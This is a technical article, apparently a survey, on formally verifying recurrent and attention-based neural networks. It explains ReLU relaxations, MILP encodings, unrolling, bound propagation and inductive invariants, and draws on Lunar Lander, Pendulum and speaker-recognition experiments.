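# Formal verification of recurrent and attention-based sequence models: what existing methods can and cannot certify

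## Sequence models, properties and proofs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a stated set. This set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot cover it. A certificate is a finding that a model has a given property, backed by a proof or a stated statistical bound.

Verifying a property requires an exact definition of it, which considerably narrows what can be verified. Bollig (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. More modest requirements can be defined exactly, for example that small changes to a picture should not change its label, or that a controller should never steer a vehicle into an obstacle.

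Most verification tools were developed for feed-forward networks, which map one input vector to one output vector. A sequence model's output depends on a series of inputs. Recurrent networks summarize earlier inputs in a stored vector, while transformers keep the earlier inputs and compute new weights for them at every position.

### Recurrent networks and attention

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to the result. The most important activation in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

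A recurrent network applies one such layer over and over and feeds its last result back in. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t-1) + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state, W_x and W_h are weight matrices, b is the bias and σ is the activation. A further linear layer computes the output, y_t = W_y h_t + b_y. The weights are the same at every step. Only the hidden state carries information about earlier inputs, so if two histories lead to the same h_t, the network treats them identically from then on.

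A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores a second vector alongside h_t. At each step, it uses gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1, to control how much of that vector to keep, overwrite and output. In a state-space model, the state update is linear in the state, h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t. Nonlinear functions are applied between layers or used to compute A and B from the input.

Transformers have no single stored vector through which the past must pass. Their basic operation, attention, computes three vectors for each position in the sequence, called its query, key and value. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the output is

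softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a key. The formula reads from the inside out. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row of scores a_1, …, a_n into positive weights that add up to 1, the i-th weight being e^(a_i) divided by the sum of all the e^(a_j). Multiplication by V gives each position a weighted average of the values. If the scaled scores of a query against two keys are 0 and ln 3, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. Models that generate text add a mask, so that each position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. A small feed-forward network follows the attention step, and a transformer stacks many such pairs.

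### Policies with memory

Memory matters most when a system has to act on incomplete information. A policy is the function that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. Under partial observability, the agent receives an observation o_t that omits part of the environment's state s_t. For example, a cart's sensor might report position but not speed. One reading is not enough to decide which way to push, but two consecutive readings give a rough idea. The policy therefore needs the history of observations and actions, and a recurrent policy compresses that history into its hidden state h_t.

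A policy and its environment form a closed loop. The action changes the state of the environment, the new state determines the next observation, the observation updates the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the next action. A proof about such a system has to follow the pair (s_t, h_t) through time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification in its description of the tool CORA. Open-loop verification examines a network's outputs over a set of inputs, such as the labels it gives to noisy versions of an image. Closed-loop verification examines the network as the controller of a dynamic system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance over some time horizon, which is the number of steps the certificate covers. Closed-loop verification also needs a model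 of how the car moves, and the certificate can be no more reliable than that model.

### Robustness and behaviour

Two kinds of property recur in the literature on sequence models. In the table, ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single entry of a vector, and argmax is the output with the highest score, which is the decision.

| | Local robustness | Behavioural property (here: safety) |
|---|---|---|
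| Fixed in advance | one input sequence x_1, …, x_T and a radius ε | a set S₀ of initial states and a set U of forbidden states |
| Claim | for all x′_1, …, x′_T with ‖x′_t − x_t‖∞ ≤ ε at every step t: argmax y′_T = argmax y_T | for all s_0 in S₀ and all t ≥ 0: s_t is not in U |
| Subject of the proof | the network | the closed loop |
| Counterexample | a slightly altered sequence that changes the decision | a trajectory that enters U |

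The meaning of a robustness claim depends on how distance is measured. Bollig uses the sum of the changes to all entries, which allows fewer simultaneous changes than the largest-entry measure with the same ε. Verifiers usually reduce the claim to checking the sign of a margin. In the standard method, which Marzari and Marchesini describe, a final linear layer computes this margin, for instance the score of the original decision minus the score of a rival, and the proof must show that it stays above zero for every permitted sequence. Safety claims also have a weaker version, in which t runs only up to a horizon T.

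For a single action, local robustness and safety can coincide. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a navigation policy with scores y_0 for forward, y_1 for left and y_2 for right. With an obstacle straight ahead, safety requires max(y_1, y_2) > y_0 for every sensor reading within ε of the nominal one, and an ordinary robustness tool can check this condition. Over many steps, local robustness does not guarantee safety, because errors can accumulate and lead the policy to a forbidden state even if it is locally robust at every step.

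### Requirements over time

"Never enter a forbidden state" is the simplest requirement on a trajectory. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for richer ones. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- "next" concerns the following step: if the warning light is on now, the motor is off at the next step.
- "always" concerns every step from now on: the car always stays at least two metres from the wall.
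- "eventually" concerns some step, now or later: the robot eventually reaches its charger.
- "until" ties two conditions together: the lift door stays shut until the lift reaches a floor. In the usual definition the lift must also actually reach one.

The operators can be combined. For example, "always (if x ≥ γ then eventually x < γ)" means that whenever a temperature x reaches a threshold γ, it must later fall below γ again. A policy violates a formula if any of its possible trajectories fails it.

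The operator affects whether checking a fixed horizon can prove or refute a requirement. One bad step refutes an "always" requirement, but even a thousand good steps do not prove it, because a later step may be bad. A requirement that the system "eventually" reaches the charger holds if every trajectory does so within the horizon, but a trajectory that has not reached it by then may still do so later. LTL also increases the computation required. The usual method translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula, and then analyses the automaton, policy and environment together. Marzari and colleagues note that this combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

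### What a verifier can answer

A verifier can answer that a property holds, that it fails (with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. A timeout counts as unknown. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how the field's annual contest scores these answers. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof, because the organisers can easily check its counterexample by running the network on that input.

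A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. Soundness alone doesn't make a tool useful, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound. In a description reprinted by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim soundness for all the network types the tool supports but completeness only for networks built from ReLUs. Many other tools have similar guarantees.

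Sound but incomplete methods mostly use over-approximation. The tool computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on the permitted inputs, and possibly others it cannot produce. The property holds if this set lies entirely outside the forbidden region and fails if it lies entirely inside. If only part of the set is inside, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any of the outputs in that part. The tool must then compute a tighter set, search for a genuine counterexample or return no verdict.

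A proof from a "sound" verifier may not hold for the network in use, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted a slightly loosened version of it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to satisfy the original specification exactly. If the network's computed output meets the conditions for a violation only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers concede that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. Unless a paper says otherwise,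 its proofs are best read as proofs about the network in exact arithmetic.

### Bounding a single ReLU

One ReLU is enough to show how over-approximation works. Suppose its input x lies somewhere in [-1, 2].

Interval bounds track only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. If x lies in [-1, 2], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], and this bound is exact. The bounds become loose if the next layer computes z = ReLU(x) − x. The true range of z is [0, 1], because z equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Interval arithmetic does not record that both terms depend on the same x, so it combines the largest value of each term with the smallest value of the other and gets [-2, 3].

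A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. For inputs in [-1, 2], the upper line joins the endpoints of the graph, (-1, 0) and (2, 2), so it is (2/3)(x + 1). For a general input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, it is u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αx for any α between 0 and 1, since αx then never exceeds max(0, x). If the input range does not straddle zero, the ReLU is a straight line on that range and needs no relaxation.

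Applied to z, the upper line gives z ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − x = 2/3 − x/3, which is at most 1 on the interval. The lower line gives z ≥ (α − 1)x. With α = 1 this lower bound is 0, so the relaxation recovers the exact range of z. With α = 0 the lower bound is only −2, no better than the interval bound. The best α depends on the quantity being bounded. For ReLU(x) itself, the line αx has its minimum, −α, at x = −1, so α = 0 gives the true lower bound of 0, while α = 1 gives only −1.

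In a deep network the tool substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the input whose extreme values are easy to compute. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent, according to the report by Ladner and colleagues. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but not unsound.

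When the bounds remain too loose, the tool can split the problem into cases. In the example, it would analyze x < 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, and the analysis would be exact because the ReLU is linear on each part. This procedure, called branch and bound, makes many verifiers complete for ReLU networks, but it also accounts for their long running times.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. To show NP-hardness, they encoded 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three literals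 each, as a question about a network.

A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a ReLU network. For a clause over x_1, x_2 and x_3, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2 − x_3). When the inputs are zeros and ones, this is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. A last neuron adds up the k clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly if some input of zeros and ones makes the sum equal to k. To force real-valued inputs to be 0 or 1, Bollig adds the output ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Any tool that could always answer the verification question quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

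In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) saw no reason to doubt the result, but they found faults in both halves of the original proof and repaired them. To show that the problem is no harder than NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a violating input and checking it, without showing that a violating input of manageable length must exist. The repaired proof instead guesses whether each ReLU is active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning 0). Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine whether a violating input with that pattern exists. The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs whose status is open. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below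 a fixed bound.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical cases are often easier. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, among other things, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their search did not have to work through all 2³⁰⁰ cases, which would have been infeasible, because many of the ReLUs did not need splitting. Still, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, every designer of a verifier must choose between a complete method that takes exponential time in the worst case and a polynomial-time relaxation that may not give an answer.

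### What memory and attention add

None of this hardness involves memory. Sequence models inherit all of it and bring two further difficulties.

One difficulty is that a recurrent network carries its hidden state through time. Each step starts from the over-approximation that the previous step produced, so the calculation treats any unreachable states in it as reachable. For example, a network might have two hidden units, no input, no activation function, and an update that rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees. If the initial states fill an upright square centred on the origin, the true set of states remains a square of the same size, rotated at each step. Interval bounds enclose the rotated square in an upright box, rotate that box, enclose the result again, and so on. The box widens by a factor of √2 at each step. After 20 steps it is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, and nearly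 all of it consists of hidden states the network cannot reach.

Exact methods do no better in general. Treating T steps as one long feed-forward network creates T copies of every ReLU, so even a tiny recurrent network soon has too many ReLUs to be an easy case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification over a bounded number of steps is NP-hard even for ReLU networks four neurons wide that take their own output as their next input. Without a bound on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output (a smooth function with values between 0 and 1), whether some input string of any length scores at least 1/2. The proof shows that such networks can simulate probabilistic automata, finite-state machines with random transitions, for which the same question was already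 known to be undecidable. A method that covers an unlimited number of steps must therefore restrict the networks it accepts or sometimes fail to answer.

The other difficulty is multiplication. In a ReLU network, every multiplication pairs an uncertain quantity with a fixed weight, so everything between two activations is linear. Attention multiplies queries by keys and softmax weights by values, and all four depend on the input. Products of two uncertain quantities are not linear or even piecewise linear, so a verifier needs separate bounds for them. LSTM gates cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

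Softmax, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) all involve the exponential function, so the theory that makes properties of ReLU networks decidable does not cover models that use them. Bollig shows that a general procedure for deciding properties of networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU would settle Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig lists as unsolved. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation.

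## Unrolling a recurrent policy over a fixed number of steps: the Lunar Lander case

A time limit makes a recurrent policy much easier to verify. Over ten steps, the policy computes a fixed function of at most ten observations. That function may be large, but it contains no loop, so the methods for feed-forward ReLU networks apply to it.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, used unrolling to verify a recurrent policy in a closed loop, and they knew of no earlier method that could. They checked requirements that either a condition holds after exactly k steps, or one condition holds until another does, within k steps. The conditions are linear inequalities on the environment's state. For example, a cart must be at most 10 units from the start of its track after five steps.

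### From a loop to a stack of layers

Unrolling replaces a recurrent network by one copy of its update per time step. The networks that Akintunde and colleagues consider have no biases and start with a hidden state of zeros, so three observations o_1, o_2 and o_3 give

h_1 = ReLU(W_x o_1)

h_2 = ReLU(W_x o_2 + W_h h_1)

h_3 = ReLU(W_x o_3 + W_h h_2)

These are the hidden layers of a feed-forward network, except that o_2 and o_3 enter after the first layer. An ordinary feed-forward network takes all its inputs at the first layer, so the earlier layers have to carry o_2 and o_3 forward to the layers that use them.

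The unrolled network can handle its inputs in two ways. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by W_x in the first layer and carries the products forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one by W_x at the time step that uses it. In both cases the carried values must bypass the ReLUs, which would set negative values to zero. Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions give the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of the chosen length, so unrolling loses no precision.

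The tests of both versions used Pendulum, a standard exercise in which a policy tries to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it. The policy had 16 hidden units and received two numbers per step, the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity. Input on demand carries these two raw numbers instead of 16 products, so at eight steps it needed 4,970 variables, compared with 11,130 for input on start. It was also faster in every test from four steps onwards. The largest gap was at eight steps with a tilt limit of π/10, where input on demand took 0.7 seconds and input on start took 693.

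The pendulum started upright or leaning very slightly to the right, and the requirement was that after n steps it should not lean more than a given angle to the left. With n = 3 and a limit of π/70 (about 0.045 radians), the verifier found a violation in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the policy keeps pushing it left, and it ends up leaning 0.046 radians to the left. A counterexample like this is often more useful to a designer than learning only that the requirement fails. Here, Akintunde and colleagues point out that the policy never pushes back, and they suggest retraining it.

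The verification problem grows quickly because the method adds a newly unrolled network for each of the policy's actions, one per step. Each network recomputes the hidden state from the beginning, so the first action needs one copy of the update, the second needs two, and the third needs three. After t steps the problem contains t(t + 1)/2 copies, as well as all the intermediate observations. The published variable counts for one to eight steps fit a cubic polynomial exactly for both versions. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, give this poor scaling as a reason to compute sets of reachable states without unrolling.

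### One ReLU as four inequalities

Unrolling leaves a system of linear maps and ReLUs. Akintunde and colleagues search it for a violation by translating it into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only the ReLUs need translating, since the linear maps can be written directly as linear constraints.

Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe y = ReLU(x) exactly with one extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

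y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x. With y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 rules out negative x. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x rules out positive x. The variable δ therefore records whether the ReLU is active. The shorter equation y = δx multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program does not allow.

Any valid bounds l and u give the same correct solutions, but the choice of bounds strongly affects how long the solver takes to find them. A MILP solver typically begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program it can solve quickly. It then branches on δ = 0 and δ = 1 where necessary. While δ is relaxed, the inequalities allow y to rise as far as the upper line of the linear relaxation described earlier. For an input range of [−1, 2], y can be as large as 2/3 at x = 0, where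 the true value is 0. For a range of [−10, 10], it can reach 5. Looser bounds therefore make the first approximation less accurate and lead to more branching.

Tight bounds can also remove δ, since a ReLU whose input range does not straddle zero is linear. When Tjeng and colleagues verified a classifier of handwritten digits using bounds computed for all possible images instead of only the slightly altered images in question, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. The average number of nodes in the search tree rose from about 2 to 650.

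### Sharing the hidden state between steps

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) includes the hidden state at each step in the MILP instead of unrolling the network. The constraints for step t can then refer to the hidden state at step t − 1, so the method does not have to recompute from the first step or pass observations through earlier layers until they are needed. It also handles policies with several recurrent layers.

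Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended this encoding to several agents and to the whole of LTL. For a requirement that some quantity stay below a limit at step t, it works as follows:

1. The tool creates variables for the initial state of the environment and the initial hidden state, with inequalities that define their permitted values.
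2. For each further step, it adds variables for the new environment state and the new hidden state. Constraints tie them to the previous step through the observation, the policy and the environment's dynamics.
3. At step t, the solver finds the largest value that the quantity can take. If this value is within the limit, the requirement holds. If not, the solution contains a complete trajectory that breaks it.

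If one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)m, so the problem grows linearly with the horizon. The environment can also be non-deterministic, so a state and an action may have many possible successors. For example, if the wind strength is unknown, the solver searches for the worst permitted wind at every step.

The 2019 and 2025 verifiers both use an exact encoding, but they solve it with Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in inexact floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances.

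The encoding also shows that the bounded problem is decidable if linear inequalities and finitely many case distinctions are enough to describe the policy, the environment and the initial states. A formula with a time limit is shorthand for a finite combination of inequalities at particular steps. For example, "always within three steps" means that a condition holds at steps 1, 2 and 3. A violation is a finite trajectory that satisfies the formula's negation, and a MILP solver can determine whether one exists.

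A tool cannot verify a formula containing "or" by checking its parts separately. If a robot turns left on some runs and right on the others, "left or right" holds on every run, although neither "left" nor "right" does. The solver has to look for a single run that violates both parts.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that, without a time limit, it is undecidable whether an agent can ever reach a given state, even if the agent has no memory.

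### Carrying interval bounds through time

The MILP needs values of l and u for every ReLU at every step. Hosseini and colleagues obtain them by bound propagation through time. They start with the smallest and largest initial value of each quantity, propagate these bounds through one step of the whole system, and use the resulting bounds as the starting point for the next step. This is fast, and sometimes the bounds are tight enough to prove the requirement by themselves. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

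Their example is a small network with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, which can take any values in [0, 1] at every step. It adds to a running value z:

z_t = ReLU(ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + z_(t-1)),  z_0 = 0

The task is to prove that z ≤ 2. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x_2 − x_1) within [0, 1] and ReLU(x_1 + x_2) within [0, 2], so their difference lies in [−2, 1]. After the outer ReLU, z_1 lies in [0, 1]. The difference can add at most 1 at each later step, so z_2 lies in [0, 2] and z_3 in [0, 3]. These bounds prove z ≤ 2 at step 2 but not at step 3.

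In fact, z is always 0. Since x_1 + x_2 is never negative, its ReLU has no effect. If x_2 ≥ x_1, the difference is (x_2 − x_1) − (x_1 + x_2) = −2x_1. If x_2 < x_1, it is −(x_1 + x_2). Neither can be positive, so the outer ReLU returns 0 at step 1, and the same calculation applies at every later step. As in the single-ReLU example, the interval bounds do not account for both terms depending on the same inputs, and here the error grows with every step.

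A linear relaxation makes a smaller error. Since x_2 − x_1 lies in [−1, 1], its upper line gives ReLU(x_2 − x_1) ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2. Subtracting x_1 + x_2 leaves 1/2 − (3/2)x_1 − (1/2)x_2, which is at most 1/2, so the upper bound on z grows by 1/2 per step instead of 1. This proves z ≤ 2 up to step 4 but fails at step 5, so a tighter relaxation only delays the failure.

The MILP gives the exact answer, and the interval bounds reduce the MILP's size. The network has three ReLUs, so three steps require nine δ variables and allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of active and inactive units. The bounds show that ReLU(x_1 + x_2) is always active, which removes one δ per step and leaves 2⁶ = 64 patterns. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. Their tool first tries to prove the requirement from the bounds alone. If that fails, it solves the MILP after fixing every ReLU whose state the bounds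 determine.

The published pseudocode would need correcting for general use, because it checks an inequality against the final bounds at only two points, one with every quantity at its lower bound and one with every quantity at its upper bound. This is enough for a limit on a single quantity, such as an angle, but not for a requirement such as x_1 − x_2 ≤ 0.5 with both inputs in [0, 1]. Both test points give a difference of 0, although the difference can reach 1. A sound check has to combine the upper bound of x_1 with the lower bound of x_2.

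### The tilt of a lunar lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three approaches on Lunar Lander, a two-dimensional simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. At each step the policy fires the main engine, fires one of two side engines, or does nothing. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the standard version describes the craft by eight numbers, including its velocities. The policy here sees only five: the two coordinates, the angle, and whether each leg touches the ground. It therefore needs its memory to estimate how fast the craft is moving and turning. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units each.

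The requirement is that after t steps the craft's tilt should be less than π/30, π/20 or π/10 radians (6, 9 or 18 degrees). Each check covers only step t, so to show that the craft stays within a limit throughout the first ten steps, the tool has to prove the requirement separately for each step. These proofs cover every permitted initial state and wind effect, but they do not cover any step after the tenth.

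The result also concerns a simplified lander. The simulator's equations involve trigonometric functions, which a MILP cannot express, so Hosseini and colleagues replace them with piecewise-linear approximations. They regard this as a minor restriction because such approximations can be made as precise as one likes. However, greater precision requires more linear pieces, which generally means more whole-number variables. A proof about an approximation also carries over to the original only if the model allows for the approximation error, for example by enlarging the set of possible next states at each step. Even then, the proof would apply only to a simulator. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems deviate from their models and change over time.

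The policy itself needs no such approximation, because it consists of ReLUs and linear maps. Hosseini and colleagues say their framework can also handle LSTMs and state-space models, but they tested only ReLU networks. An LSTM's gates would need their own approximations.

For the π/30 limit, the table gives the time in seconds to reach a proof or a counterexample. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

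| Steps | Unrolling | Direct MILP | Direct MILP with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from sharing the hidden state, which makes the direct MILP about 110 times as fast as unrolling at five steps. Interval bounds help most at the beginning, where they settle the question without any MILP. Across the three tilt limits, the published times show that the bounds give a speed-up over the direct MILP of 1.3 to 1.7 times from step 4 to step 8 and 3.5 to 4 times at step 10, which is less than the order of magnitude or so that Hosseini and colleagues report in their summary for larger horizons. All these times come from a single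 trained policy, and Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks.

Solving time grew much faster than the number of variables. The policy has 64 ReLUs, so the MILP needs up to 320 of the δ variables for five steps and 640 for ten, plus those for the environment. Doubling the horizon squares the number of possible patterns, from 2³²⁰ to 2⁶⁴⁰. The solver rules out nearly all of these without examining them one by one, but going from five steps to ten still made the direct MILP 18 times as slow and the version with interval bounds 8 times as slow. The intervals tend to widen from step to step, as they did in the example, so they fix fewer ReLUs at the later steps.

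Running time grew similarly in a second experiment on Simple Spread, where two or four agents have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether, within a limited number of steps, one agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. Each agent's policy had only two recurrent layers of eight units, but the running time still grew almost exponentially over the nine steps they tested.

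For the lander, the fastest method's running time doubled about every 1.7 steps between steps 5 and 10. At that rate, it would reach the 10,000-second limit around step 18. A landing in the standard simulation usually takes hundreds of steps.

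## Proving that a recurrent policy stays safe forever: invariants, Cart Pole and Pendulum

An inductive invariant removes the time limit. It is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave, so a proof about one step covers any number of steps. For a policy with memory, the set has to consist of pairs (s, h) of an environment state and a hidden state, because the next action depends on both. To prove that a closed loop never enters a forbidden region, a verifier makes three checks on a candidate set I:

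1. I contains every initial pair.
2. Every step from a pair in I leads to another pair in I.
3. No pair in I has a forbidden environment state.

Checks 1 and 2 show that the loop never leaves I, and check 3 shows that it is safe there.

The small network z_t from the previous section has the invariant {z = 0}. The running value starts at 0, so check 1 holds. If z_(t-1) = 0, the earlier calculation gives z_t = 0 for all inputs in [0, 1], so check 2 holds. Since 0 ≤ 2, the requirement z ≤ 2 holds at every step. Interval bounds cannot prove check 2, because from z = 0 they only show that the next value is in [0, 1], which is not inside {z = 0}. A MILP can prove it with only two δ variables, however long the network runs.

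A requirement can hold forever and still fail check 2. This happens in the earlier network whose update rotates its two hidden units by 45 degrees, if both units start between −1 and 1. The corners of this starting square are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin and rotation preserves distance, so neither unit ever exceeds 1.5 in magnitude. Yet the set of all states within that limit is not an invariant, because it contains (1.5, 1.5), which the next step moves to (0, 2.12). The network never reaches (1.5, 1.5), but check 2 covers every state in the candidate set. A disc of radius √2 passes all three checks, but no upright box around the starting square does, because the rotation always moves part of the box outside its original boundary.

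When an "always" requirement is true, the set of all reachable states is an invariant that proves it. The hard part is finding an invariant that a verifier can describe and check, so most methods search only among sets of a particular shape.

### Linear bounds on hidden units

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, search for bounds that grow linearly with time. If v_t is the value of a hidden unit after step t, they look for two slopes such that α_l·t ≤ v_t ≤ α_u·t. Their running example is a network with one hidden unit,

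v_t = ReLU(v_(t-1) + x_t),  v_0 = 0

with inputs between −3 and 3. The task is to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps. The method works as follows:

1. It cuts the loop by turning the stored value v_(t-1) into an ordinary input m, and it adds the time t as another input. The result is a feed-forward network that computes a single step and has only one neuron more than the recurrent network.
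2. It proposes a bound, here m ≤ 3(t − 1).
3. A feed-forward verifier checks that one step preserves the bound. It does, because m + x_t is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t.
4. The verifier then checks the requirement for all t from 1 to 5 and all m within the bound. At t = 5, m is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

For one hidden unit, the tool uses binary search to find the slope. It raises the slope if step 3 fails, because the bound is too tight, and lowers it if step 4 fails, because the bound is too loose. If the remaining range of slopes becomes very small and no proof has been found, the tool stops.

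Bounding several units in one layer is harder, because the proof of each bound relies on the others, and loosening one can break another. Jacoby and colleagues use a MILP solver to choose all the slopes of a layer together, making the bounds as tight as it can. The MILP covers every step up to the horizon, but only one layer at a time. The feed-forward verifier then checks the candidate bounds independently.

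The guarantee holds only up to a maximum time T_max, which the user chooses. In the example, the bound v_t ≤ 3t holds at every step, but six inputs of 3 in a row bring v to 18, which violates the requirement. With a second recurrent layer, even the bounds can depend on T_max. Suppose a unit w adds up the values of v, so that w_t = ReLU(w_(t-1) + v_t). Constant inputs of 3 then give w_t = 3t(t + 1)/2, which eventually exceeds any linear bound.

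For five steps, Jacoby and colleagues propose w_t ≤ 9t. This bound is true, since w_5 is at most 45, but it is not inductive. At step 4, the one-step check must include the case w_3 = 27 and v_4 = 12, whose sum of 39 exceeds 9 · 4 = 36. The smallest slope that passes the check through step 4 is 12, which allows w_5 to reach 63. A tool that requires inductive bounds must therefore use a looser bound than the true one.

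### Two thousand proofs about speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks that identify a speaker among 20 candidates. Each network has about 220 neurons, but only two to eight of them have memory. The tests used 25 randomly selected inputs, each held constant over time, and horizons of 2 to 20 steps, for 2,850 queries in total. In each query, the verifier checked whether changing each input entry by at most 0.01 could lift the runner-up's score above the winner's at the last step. A proof does not rule out a switch to one of the other 18 speakers, so it establishes a weaker property than local robustness.

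The tool proved 1,919 of the queries (67%) and left 931 unresolved. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs the tool could prove at each of four horizons.

| Units with memory | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Average time at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8.6 s |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15.2 s |
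| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 264.4 s |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 24.3 s |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8.2 s |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71.3 s |

Longer horizons reduce this method's precision more than they slow it down. On a smaller network, it answered a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the 2019 unrolling tool had no answer after 24 hours. But its bounds widen with t, whereas the neurons' values usually level off. The linear form cannot express a bound like "this unit never exceeds 5", which a proof for unlimited time would typically need. Jacoby and colleagues see a need for more expressive invariants. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues instead computed polytopes (regions with flat faces) as invariants for networks that model decision-making in neuroscience.

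### Growing a set and shrinking one

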